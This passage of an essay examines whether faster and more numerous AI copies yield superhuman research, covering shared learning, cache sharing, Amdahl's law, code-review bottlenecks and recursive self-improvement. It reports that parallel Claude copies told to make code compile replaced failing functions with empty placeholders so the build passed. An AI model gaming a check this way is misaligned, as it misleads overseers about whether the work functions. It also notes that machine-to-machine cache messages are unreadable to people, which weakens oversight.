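independent ones. With a million conversations and a correlation of just 0.01, that is about 100. The formula doesn't describe everything a model might learn, but it shows how quickly repetition can eat up an advantage in numbers.

A million copies that each work for one day also work those days at the same time, rather than one after another as a person does. A lawyer in her tenth year can take on cases that would have been too hard for her in her first, and she learns from them because of what she already knows. The copies all start at the same level, and none of them finds out how a two-year lawsuit ends. Repeating the process daily would let the model build on earlier lessons, but it would still have to wait two years for the verdict.

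Parallel experience is much more useful for rare events than for common ones. A doctor might never see a disease that affects one patient in 100,000, but a million copies of an AI system that each saw one patient a day would see about ten cases daily. If the copies shared their weights, every copy could learn from all ten.

No major developer has announced a flagship language model that learns this way after release. Companies may train a later model on customers' conversations, which lets it learn from what many copies encountered, but this takes months.

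Some narrower systems come closer. Social media companies continually update the programs that choose what each user sees, based on what all the users click. Cursor, a maker of programming software, has said that it updates the model behind its autocomplete feature several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accept. Both kinds of system learn from many users at once, as Hinton described, but they mostly learn which of a few options people prefer, which is much narrower than the general experience that Steinhardt's 2,500 years suggests.

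### Sharing internal states

Copies could also share what they are thinking without changing their weights. At present they usually do this in text, which seems very inefficient. DeepSeek-R1 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 129,000, so one token can carry at most 17 bits. The model's cache holds about 281,000 bits for each token, so a copy that sends one token to another copy appears to pass on less than a ten-thousandth of the internal state stored for that token.

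Identical copies, though, lose much less by communicating in text than this suggests. A model computes its cache by applying its weights to the text, so a second copy with the same weights can rebuild the cache by reading the same text. If the first copy sends everything it has read and written, the second can recover nearly all of the first copy's state. They lose information when the first copy sends a short summary instead, as the twenty readers of the case file would.

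Sending the cache directly therefore mainly saves time, and only if the connection is fast enough. For a text of 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1's cache takes up about 3.5 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of a billion bits a second would take 28 seconds, while a machine that reads 15,000 tokens a second could rebuild it from the text in about 7. Over the much faster links inside a data centre, sending the cache could take less than a tenth of a second.

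Models with different weights can't rebuild each other's caches from text. To share caches, they would need something like the shared format that Bostrom said machine minds might lack. In 2025 researchers tested one solution, called Cache-to-Cache, in which a small trained network converts one model's cache into a form that another can use. They reported that pairs of models using it answered a few percentage points more accurately than pairs exchanging text, and in about half the time.

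That gain is useful but very small next to the 16,000-fold difference in bits. Most of the extra bits apparently have little to do with the answer. The method also needs a converter for each pair of models, and people can't read the messages, which makes it harder to check what the models are doing.

### When more copies stop helping

The more copies work on a job, the more they have to keep track of each other. A group of *n* copies has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 2,016 for Sumner's 64 copies and about 450 million for Anthropic's 30,000 agents, too many for every agent to talk to every other.

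Sumner's copies hardly communicated. They followed the same guide, consulted the same table and worked on different files, but within two minutes they were interfering with each other. One copy set aside unfinished changes in the shared folder, another restored them, and then a command deleted uncommitted work. Giving each copy its own folder would have filled the disk, so Sumner divided the copies among four folders. He also banned the commands that had caused the trouble, along with all slow ones.

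Identical copies also tend to make identical mistakes. When Sumner told them to get the code to compile, copies began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, so the code compiled but those functions no longer did anything. He changed the instructions, and the copies stopped doing this within a few hours. A manager with 64 human employees would probably have seen fewer of them make that mistake, but would have found it harder to correct them all at once.

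Having copies check each other's work has a similar weakness. The reviewers caught many serious bugs, partly because they hadn't seen the author's reasoning and had no reason to trust it. Most of the 19 faults that got through, though, came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. A reviewer with the same weights as the author may well miss the same differences.

Copies can do well at research when they share what they find. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on one research problem and posted their findings to a common forum. They recovered 97% of the performance gap they were trying to close, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. Measuring how much the forum contributed would require comparing these agents with nine others that worked alone.

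In 2025, researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared teams of agents with single agents more directly, on several kinds of task. On financial analysis, where agents could examine different parts of a question separately, the best kind of team did about 80% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The agents had a limited number of tokens and had to use some of them on messages to each other, which left fewer for the plan.

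## Whether faster thinking can replace better thinking

Extra speed and extra copies both let a system do more thinking about a problem. Premise 4 is that enough thinking of ordinary quality produces results that people could not reach. In the weak sense, this means people could not reach them by a given deadline, which is already true of some work, such as Sumner's translation of Bun. In the strong sense, it means people would never reach them, however long they worked. The best-known objection to the strong sense is that a dog's mind would not arrive at human insights no matter how fast it ran.

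### The fast-thinking dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. At a million times normal speed, those years would take about nine hours. He used the example to distinguish "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which involves more than speed, though he found it hard to say what.

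Vinge thinks even weak superhumanity could be powerful. He imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. The prisoner could spend ten years on an escape plan while about five minutes passed outside. But the jailers might well have thought of the same plan given ten years, so the prisoner's only advantage is time.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) used the example of a dog to argue against an intelligence explosion. A dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess, he argued, and human intelligence depends on years of experience and training that a higher clock speed may not replace. He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but denied that an intelligence explosion would follow.

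The example shows that speed can't supply an ability that is missing altogether. Premise 4, however, starts with a system with human-level ability, which can already play chess. So the objection works only if some problems are as far beyond people as chess is beyond dogs.

*Genius dogs*, a message to an online discussion list (Bostrom, 1997), gives one reason to doubt this. Bostrom pointed out that any person of normal intelligence with enough scrap paper could act as a universal Turing machine, and so carry out by hand any calculation a computer can. A dog can't follow written instructions, however fast it thinks. So people may have crossed a threshold that dogs have not.

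Running a language model by hand would have little practical value, even for someone who thought very fast. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion multiplications and additions per token. At ten seconds each, one token would take a person 44,000 years, or 16 days if they were sped up a million times. Somebody would also have to supply the model, and the skill would lie in the model rather than in the person doing the arithmetic.

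*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) offers two other replies to Walsh. The first is that a machine might develop more powerful mental representations than people have. That may be true, but it would make the machine's thinking better, not just faster, so it can't support an argument that relies on speed alone. The second is that engineers might emulate a human brain in software, and the emulation would presumably start with human abilities instead of a dog's.

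### Could a fast mind build a better one?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom accepts that speed, collective and quality superintelligence are good at different things. But according to *Superintelligence 5*, he argues that each could eventually lead to the others, so they have the same "indirect reach" even though their "direct reach" (the tasks they can do as they are) differs. For example, a fast mind that couldn't solve a problem might spend a century of its own time designing a mind that could.

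This reply assumes that a fast mind could directly design a better one. If the design depended on an insight that no human-level mind could have, the extra century would not help. Walsh draws a related distinction between the ability to do a task and the ability to improve at it. He wrote that better speech recognition had not improved the learning algorithms behind it, because people had to do that. His example is dated now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, but people still supervise and direct the work.

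Bostrom's reply also assumes that the improvements don't shrink too quickly. Walsh imagines a system in which each improvement is half the size of the one before. If it starts with an intelligence of 1 and first gains ½, its total is

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

Chalmers used the same kind of series for the speed explosion, but its shrinking terms were periods of time, in years, so speed passed every limit within a fixed time. Because the gains are what shrink here, a faster designer would approach the limit of 2 sooner but would never pass it.

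In some problems, the work also grows so fast that extra speed hardly helps. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that examined every possibility would need 35 times as much work to look one move further ahead. Since 35⁴ is about 1.5 million, making the program a million times faster would let it look only about four moves further. To look much deeper, it has to choose well which moves to ignore. Walsh notes that such limits often apply only to the worst cases and that AI uses heuristics (rules of thumb) to get around them, but a better heuristic improves the quality of the thinking.

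Human science is a rough test of whether more thinking keeps producing more progress. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader claimed that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists had probably risen by about as much, so total progress would have stayed about the same. The reader hadn't published the data, and others doubted that cutting science back to its size in the 1700s would leave progress unchanged.

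They also disagreed about the cause. The first reader blamed the limited attention of the scientific community, which can't absorb most of what it produces. If that is right, a machine that could read and use everything might escape the problem. Another reader, who had worked on graphene, thought that scientists had already made the easy discoveries, since each of his experiments had to be much more complicated than the last. In that case, a faster machine would face the same hard problems, and each new result would use up more of its extra speed.

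### Faster models are usually worse

Today's designers often have to give up quality to get speed. Erdil stressed this trade-off when he argued that clock speed is a poor measure of how fast AI systems think. Smaller models and models with fewer layers run faster but are usually less capable.

In the comments on Erdil's post, another reader suggested comparing speeds only on tasks that both people and AI systems can do. The reader thought that language models in 2024 were already 10 to 100 times faster than people by that standard. Erdil answered that by the same logic a pocket calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. He meant that whether AI systems will speed up history depends on hard tasks, so their speed on easy ones is weak evidence.

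Celeris-1, a model the company Celeris released in July 2026, is an extreme case. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Celeris* listed it at 1,521 tokens a second, with a score of 6 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and office work. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists Opus 5 at 54 tokens a second, with a score of 51 on the same version of the index. Celeris-1 was 28 times faster but scored less than an eighth as much.

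Part of that gap exists because Celeris-1 answers without first writing out its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning turned off, a fairer comparison, scored 28. The table also includes GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, with figures from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Luna*.

| Model and setting | Tokens per second | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Celeris-1, no reasoning | 1,521 | 6 |
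| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 64 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum reasoning | up to 160 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 73 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | 54 | 51 |

The speeds depend on the service as well as the model. A later Artificial Analysis page, *Celeris-1*, lists the same model at only 720 tokens a second, perhaps partly because the firm had begun to include the wait for the first token.

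Developers can also sell speed without reducing quality, as OpenAI does with its Fast mode. In August 2025, according to Willison (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot offered its Kimi K2 model at 40 tokens a second instead of 10. The faster service cost twice as much at first, and Moonshot planned to charge four times as much in September.

### What longer thinking buys

A fast model can use the time it saves to think for longer, which is the most direct way to turn speed into quality. Artificial Analysis tested Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at five reasoning settings. The table shows each model's score on the index and how many millions of tokens it used across the whole index.

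| Setting | Opus 5: tokens (millions) | Opus 5: score | Sol: tokens (millions) | Sol: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 26 | 39 | 13 | 33 |
| Medium | 49 | 45 | 21 | 39 |
| High | 81 | 48 | 34 | 42 |
| Extra high | 111 | 50 | 51 | 44 |
| Maximum | 140 | 51 | 90 | 47 |

Both models gained about 5 points on average each time they doubled the number of tokens, but the gains shrank as token use rose. For Opus 5, going from low to medium took 23 million more tokens and added 6 points, while the last step took 29 million more and added only 1. Sol's gains shrank less at the top, where 39 million more tokens added 3 points.

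These gains are still worth having. Sol needs about seven times as many tokens at the maximum setting as at the low one. If OpenAI's Ultrafast service ran 14 times faster than Standard, as the company says it can, it could run Sol at the maximum setting in half the time Standard takes at the low one, and Sol would score 14 points more. Further speed would add much less to the score. If the average rate continued, another ten points would take four times as many tokens, and the flattening suggests it would take more.

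Longer thinking can make up for a weaker model, but only to a limited extent. Luna scored 37 at maximum reasoning, above Sol's 33 on low but below Sol's 39 on medium. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra*, which uses an older version of the index, shows much the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Terra, which is cheaper and faster than Opus 5, rose from 35 without reasoning to 57 at its maximum, between Opus 5's scores of 52 on low and 59 on medium.

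The extra thinking also uses up the speed advantage. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* reports that the model averaged 25.5 minutes per task at maximum reasoning on a later version of the index, twice the median for models in its price range.

### Repeated attempts need a way of checking

A fast system can also try the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

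1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer. But the system still has to recognise that answer among about 99 wrong ones. In 2024, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere gave a model 250 attempts at each of a set of software bugs. It fixed 16% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250, and tests could confirm which fixes worked. On problems without an automatic check, the team found that choosing the most common answer gave little further improvement after several hundred attempts.

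Mathematics has an unusually reliable check in Lean, a programming language for proofs whose checker accepts or rejects each proof. Mathematicians therefore don't have to trust the model, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Claims made without such checks can be badly wrong. In October 2025, OpenAI's vice president for science said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had only found published solutions.

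Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) reported a controlled test. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 that were open, significant and apparently difficult. Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, in 15 and 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

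Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, outside the rules of the benchmark. It solved three more problems. The results differed greatly from one problem to another:

- It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four.
- It solved a third in two of four attempts, and two others in one of three.
- It made 172 attempts at the remaining problems and solved none of them.

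Astra thus succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had had a 7% chance, the odds of six successes in six attempts at a given problem would have been one in several million. The chance of success depends heavily on the problem, and more attempts don't help at all where *p* is zero, so the formula above can badly overstate the value of repetition if it uses one average *p* for every problem.

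Failures also made the work expensive. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The original run cost roughly $20,000, so Epoch AI spent about eleven times as much to get two and a half times as many solutions.

It is unclear whether Astra succeeded by thinking better or by thinking more. The other four models had the same budget and solved nothing, which suggests quality mattered, though two successes are too few to rank the models. But Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that even a famous problem may need only a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. A tireless system of ordinary ability might find such a change. Whether premise 4 then held in its strong sense would depend on why people had missed the change. If they had not tried enough combinations, speed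 could be enough.

By 29 October, the number of these problems solved had risen to 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. To tell how much of this progress came from extra computing, outsiders would need to know how many attempts failed and what they cost. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announcements of AI results in mathematics often leave this out.

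Even in mathematics, checking an answer can take more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a known result that Lean's library lacked. A model in Epoch AI's test might therefore find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Human referees can check proofs in ordinary language, but they are slow and scarce. The First Proof project needed thirty experts to review 39 submissions from four AI systems.

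### Short and long time budgets

METR tested the effect of extra time more directly in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems in machine learning, such as making a program run faster on an AI chip. AI agents and human experts attempted the same problems, and a program scored the results. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

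The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times faster than people, so they tried many solutions early on. But the experts gained more from additional hours. This is close to what we would expect from the fast-dog argument, except that the agents were already capable enough to beat the experts when time was short.

The models in that test are now old, and the eight-hour crossover is no guide to current ones. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites several newer tests in which agents beat expert human performance, including one on improving the training of small language models. In each test, a program could measure whether a change had helped, so the agents could try many changes and keep the good ones.

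Reports about AI progress often quote another METR measure, the time horizon, which is easy to mistake for a measure of speed. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's results. In simplified form, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)*ᵝ*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is four hours and *β* is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a task that takes a person one hour, a 50% chance at four hours and a 20% chance at sixteen.

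None of these times measures how long the model takes. The model might finish the four-hour task in ten minutes or two days, and its horizon would be four hours either way. If engineers made it write ten times faster without changing its answers, its horizon would stay the same. Extra speed could raise the horizon only indirectly, for example by giving the model time for more attempts before a deadline. A longer horizon shows that a model can do harder or longer work, so the horizon is closer to a measure of quality than of speed.

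### Research that no program can score

Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents would do when no program could measure their progress. They took the central research questions from two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credits for computing. The original papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

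The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected that the agents had chosen data and experiments without good reasons and drawn conclusions the evidence didn't support.

Both agents finished with hours to spare and had used less than half of their budget for the model, so lack of time was not the cause. Each had dropped its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, or 7% of the time available, and didn't fundamentally change its approach afterwards. If the model had been ten times faster, the agents would probably have reached the same dead ends sooner.

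Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents needed to redesign the experiments, but they mostly added caveats to their existing results. A check that accepts or rejects a proof is enough for a system that can keep producing new candidates, but it is much less useful to one that keeps revising the same bad idea.

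Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading work written by AI. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and it failed in nearly all the same ways. They plan to test newer models on more papers, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may show better judgement about when to start again.

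## How the advantages multiply and what slows them down

Premise 5 is that speed, copies and long hours multiply one another, and that steps which stay slow do not cancel the gain. The simplest estimate of the combined advantage is a product in which each factor compares the system with one person:

advantage = copies × serial speed × hours worked × quality per step

Suppose a developer runs 100 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol at its Standard speed, which is about six times as fast as condensed inner speech, and each step achieves half as much as a person's would. The copies work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a person's 40. Multiplying these factors (100 × 6 × 4.2 × 0.5) gives 1,260, so together the copies should do a year of one person's work in about seven hours.

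Sumner's translation of Bun offers a check on this kind of estimate. He had up to 64 copies working around the clock, each about eight times faster than a person if they ran at the rate implied for Claude Fable 5. Leaving quality aside, multiplying the number of copies by their speed advantage and their longer hours gives about 2,150 times the speed of one person. But if three engineers would have needed a year, as he estimates, the copies together worked only about 100 times as fast as one engineer. Much of the gap comes from waiting, corrections and periods when fewer copies were running.

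Multiplying the advantages together is valid only if the work can be divided among the copies. A proof in which every line depends on the one before can't be divided this way. The copies also need their inputs on time, since a copy waiting for a test result gains nothing from its speed. And their errors must not accumulate. A person who gets 99.9% of steps right has a 61% chance of finishing a 500-step job without a mistake, while a copy that gets 99% right has a 0.7% chance. The copy is less than 1% less accurate per step, which would hardly change the product, but it is about 90 times less likely to finish the job without a mistake. Tests can catch mistakes along the way, though the job then has to wait for the tests.

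### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a standard formula for jobs in which only part of the work gets faster. It takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on work that can be accelerated, and *s* is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose 90 days of work in a 100-day project becomes 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, the other ten stay the same, and the project takes 10.9 days, a speed-up of about 9. Making the accelerated work 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would save less than one more day.

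| Share of the work accelerated | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

The advantages multiply only within the part of the job that the copies can do, so the product of copies, speed, hours and quality is *s* in this formula. If the 100 copies of Sol could do 90% of a project 1,260 times faster, the whole project would finish 9.9 times faster.

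Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job, but people with a fast tool can choose different jobs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years, so nobody would otherwise have done the work. An organisation that looks for tasks with few slow steps can gain much more than the law predicts for its old mix of tasks.

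### A 5.6-fold gain on office work

GDPval is a set of tasks modelled on professional work, such as preparing a report or a spreadsheet. Cerebras tested OpenAI's Ultrafast service on it in July 2026, and Er reports that Ultrafast finished the tasks 5.6 times faster from start to finish, with no loss of quality. If the comparison was with Standard, which OpenAI says is up to 14 times slower at writing, Amdahl's law gives the share of the time that did not get faster:

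1 ÷ 5.6 = (1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ 14, so 1 − *p* ≈ 12%

Presumably most of that 12% went to running tools and opening files. The same amount of time would make up about two-thirds of the Ultrafast run, so a model twice as fast as Ultrafast would raise the gain only from 5.6 to 6.8.

However, the comparison may not have been with Standard. Cerebras describes its baseline as GPT-5.6 Sol on medium reasoning in Codex, without naming the service. Codex also has a Fast mode, which runs at about 100 tokens a second according to *The Sol Also Rises*, a newsletter article from about the time of the model's announcement.

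| Possible baseline | Ultrafast's lead in writing speed | Share of the original time not accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14 | 12% |
| Fast, at about 100 tokens a second | 7.5 | 5% |
| Fast, at 2.5 times Standard | 5.6 | 0% |

The last row is hard to believe, because it would mean that the model never waited for a tool. The 12% is probably an upper estimate, since 14 is OpenAI's maximum and a smaller lead would leave less time to explain. The 12% also covers only delays inside the test. GDPval supplies the files for each task, so the model never waits for a client to find a missing invoice.

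### What happens to the extra code

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025 of using AI to double their pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally checks before it is added. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

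The company reached its target after ten months, when the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as before. Some of that growth may have had other causes. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for anything that affected all developers in the same month, their main estimate was 1.46 times. The pull requests also got larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

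Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The company coped mostly by having software do the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. People also looked less closely, and the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

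In terms of Amdahl's law, the company kept making gains by shrinking the slow part of the job. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers had to reverse, which suggests that quality did not drop sharply, but this measure misses outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so they regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

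AI code review may not relieve the remaining human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers' review practices, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling a growing volume of changes. However, the study's interviews suggest that heavy workloads lead teams to adopt AI review, so a simple comparison of users and non-users would make the tool look less helpful than it is.

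A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed the work beyond review. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete tools raised the number of saved changes by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But the 180% gain came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. More new apps reached the app stores, without a matching rise in downloads.

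Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to human bottlenecks. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that extra AI effort is a poor replacement for missing human effort. In the usual formula for such a relationship, with human effort held constant, output is

1 ÷ ∛((1 − *a*) + *a* ÷ *x*³)

where *x* is the factor by which AI raises coding and *a* is the weight of coding in the result. Amdahl's law has the same form without the cube and the cube root, and corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, so this estimate implies an even tighter bottleneck. If 2.8 times as much coding yields 1.3 times as many releases, *a* is about 0.57, and unlimited coding would raise releases by only 33%. The calculation is crude, since a count of saved changes is a poor measure of AI effort, and firms can reorganise the human work. But it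 suggests that these developers had already received most of the gain available from faster coding alone.

Anthropic's own figures follow the same pattern. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate of their output was about four times what it would have been without AI. Yet in its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI makes its research significantly faster, but that it does not yet believe the research is moving twice as fast as it otherwise would, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

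| Source | Close to the model's work | Closer to the final result |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues, autonomous agents | Saved changes: 2.8 times | Releases: 1.3 times |
| The same study, interactive agents, as IT Brew reports | Lines of code: 8.4 times | Releases: 1.2 times |
| He and colleagues, July 2025 to April 2026 | Spending on Claude Code per developer: 20 times | Pull requests per developer: 1.7 times |
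| Anthropic | Code per engineer: 8 times | Pace of research: under 2 times |

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks the true gain at Anthropic is larger than the last row implies. Kwa (2026) argues that eight times as much code means more than twice as much research per person under every standard economic model he considered. Others at METR disagree. He assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as one written before 2025. If agents write longer programs for the same purpose, or programs that people would not have bothered to write, his conclusion no longer follows.

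### People as the slow step

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures more directly how often agents need people. The company examined tasks that its researchers gave to agents and estimated how long each would have taken a person. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

Interventions like these can keep the advantages of speed and copying from multiplying, because either one alone can use up a researcher's attention. Suppose each task needs ten minutes of that attention, so one researcher can get at most six tasks done in an hour. If an agent takes an hour per task, six copies are enough to reach that limit. If agents become ten times faster, one copy is enough, and the other five don't increase output.

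By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to grow as fast as the agents' running time. People still choose which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning is only a tiny fraction of what the agents write. OpenAI also expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, as Amdahl's law would predict.

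Developers can remove people from the loop, but they may lose some of what those people contributed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic describes its shortage of human review as a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The company now has Claude check every proposed change to its code. When it tested Claude on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Human reviewers had missed those bugs, so the tool is useful, but it would have missed the other two-thirds.

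### Can thought hurry an experiment?

Some steps are limited by the speed of physical processes rather than by people. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a chemist would still have to wait five years to test directly whether a new ship coating lasts that long in seawater. Skeptics of rapid AI-driven progress expect such waits to take up most of the time once thinking is fast.

A fast thinker could simulate the coating instead, but only if scientists understand the process well enough to model it, and they usually need experiments to find out whether the model is right. Simulation therefore helps most in fields with a lot of existing data, and much less with a material nobody has tested.

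A fast thinker could also choose its experiments better. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 1,000 doses that has an effect, and every higher dose also has one. Testing the doses in order could take 999 tests, but starting in the middle and halving the range each time takes at most ten. A yes-or-no test gives at most one bit of information, so if all 1,000 answers are equally likely at the start, even the fastest thinker can't reliably find the right one in fewer than ten such tests.

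Running tests in parallel can shorten the search further:

| Tests at once | Rounds needed | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 |

If each round takes a month, the chemist could get the answer in one month instead of ten, at about 100 times the cost in materials. But the search can't take less than a month, however fast anyone thinks, because the length of each round depends on chemistry. Thought can only reduce the number of rounds and eliminate the delays between them.

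Delays between rounds of experiments can last overnight. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch in the evening and look at the results the next morning, and OpenAI expects Ultrafast to let them complete several rounds in one working day. This should work when the experiment consists mostly of a model searching, writing and analysing. When the overnight work is training another model, a faster assistant will save time only on the steps before and after the training.

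### Scarce computing power

Most experiments in AI research are programs, so they have to wait for chips rather than for physical processes such as corrosion or cell growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other preliminary work, and only 10% to final training runs. A thousand copies of a brilliant researcher could design a thousand experiments in an hour but lack the chips to run them.

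The copies also need the same chips as their experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies have not published the share, but if it had risen from 0.1% to 10%, the agents would be taking up a tenth of the computing that researchers could otherwise use for experiments.

An episode at OpenAI that August shows how scarce chips are. After the company restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2% in a week. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall, evidently because researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting.

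AI systems can ease the shortage by reducing the computing time that experiments need. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. If researchers could apply such gains to all their experiments, they could run many more on the same chips. But developers have already heavily optimised their main training programs, and a program that uses a chip at half its capacity can at most double its speed unless its method changes.

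Results from small experiments may also not hold for large models. The nine Claude agents that shared their findings on a forum used 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing, but their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past advances in AI methods helped large models more than small ones, so researchers may need large, slow training runs to find future advances.

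### When speed feeds back into AI research

If AI systems speed up AI research, that research may produce better AI systems, which speed up the research further, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. Cunningham and colleagues use economic models to ask when such a loop could keep accelerating without more researchers or chips.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Suppose a new model scores one point higher, and this raises the amount of effective research by a fraction *e*. In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of training have both roughly tripled annually, so they assume that efficiency also rises by *e*. Past data suggest that efficiency gains then add about 6.5 × *e* points to the next model's score. The loop sustains itself if one point leads to more than one further point:

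6.5 × *e* > 1, so *e* > 15%

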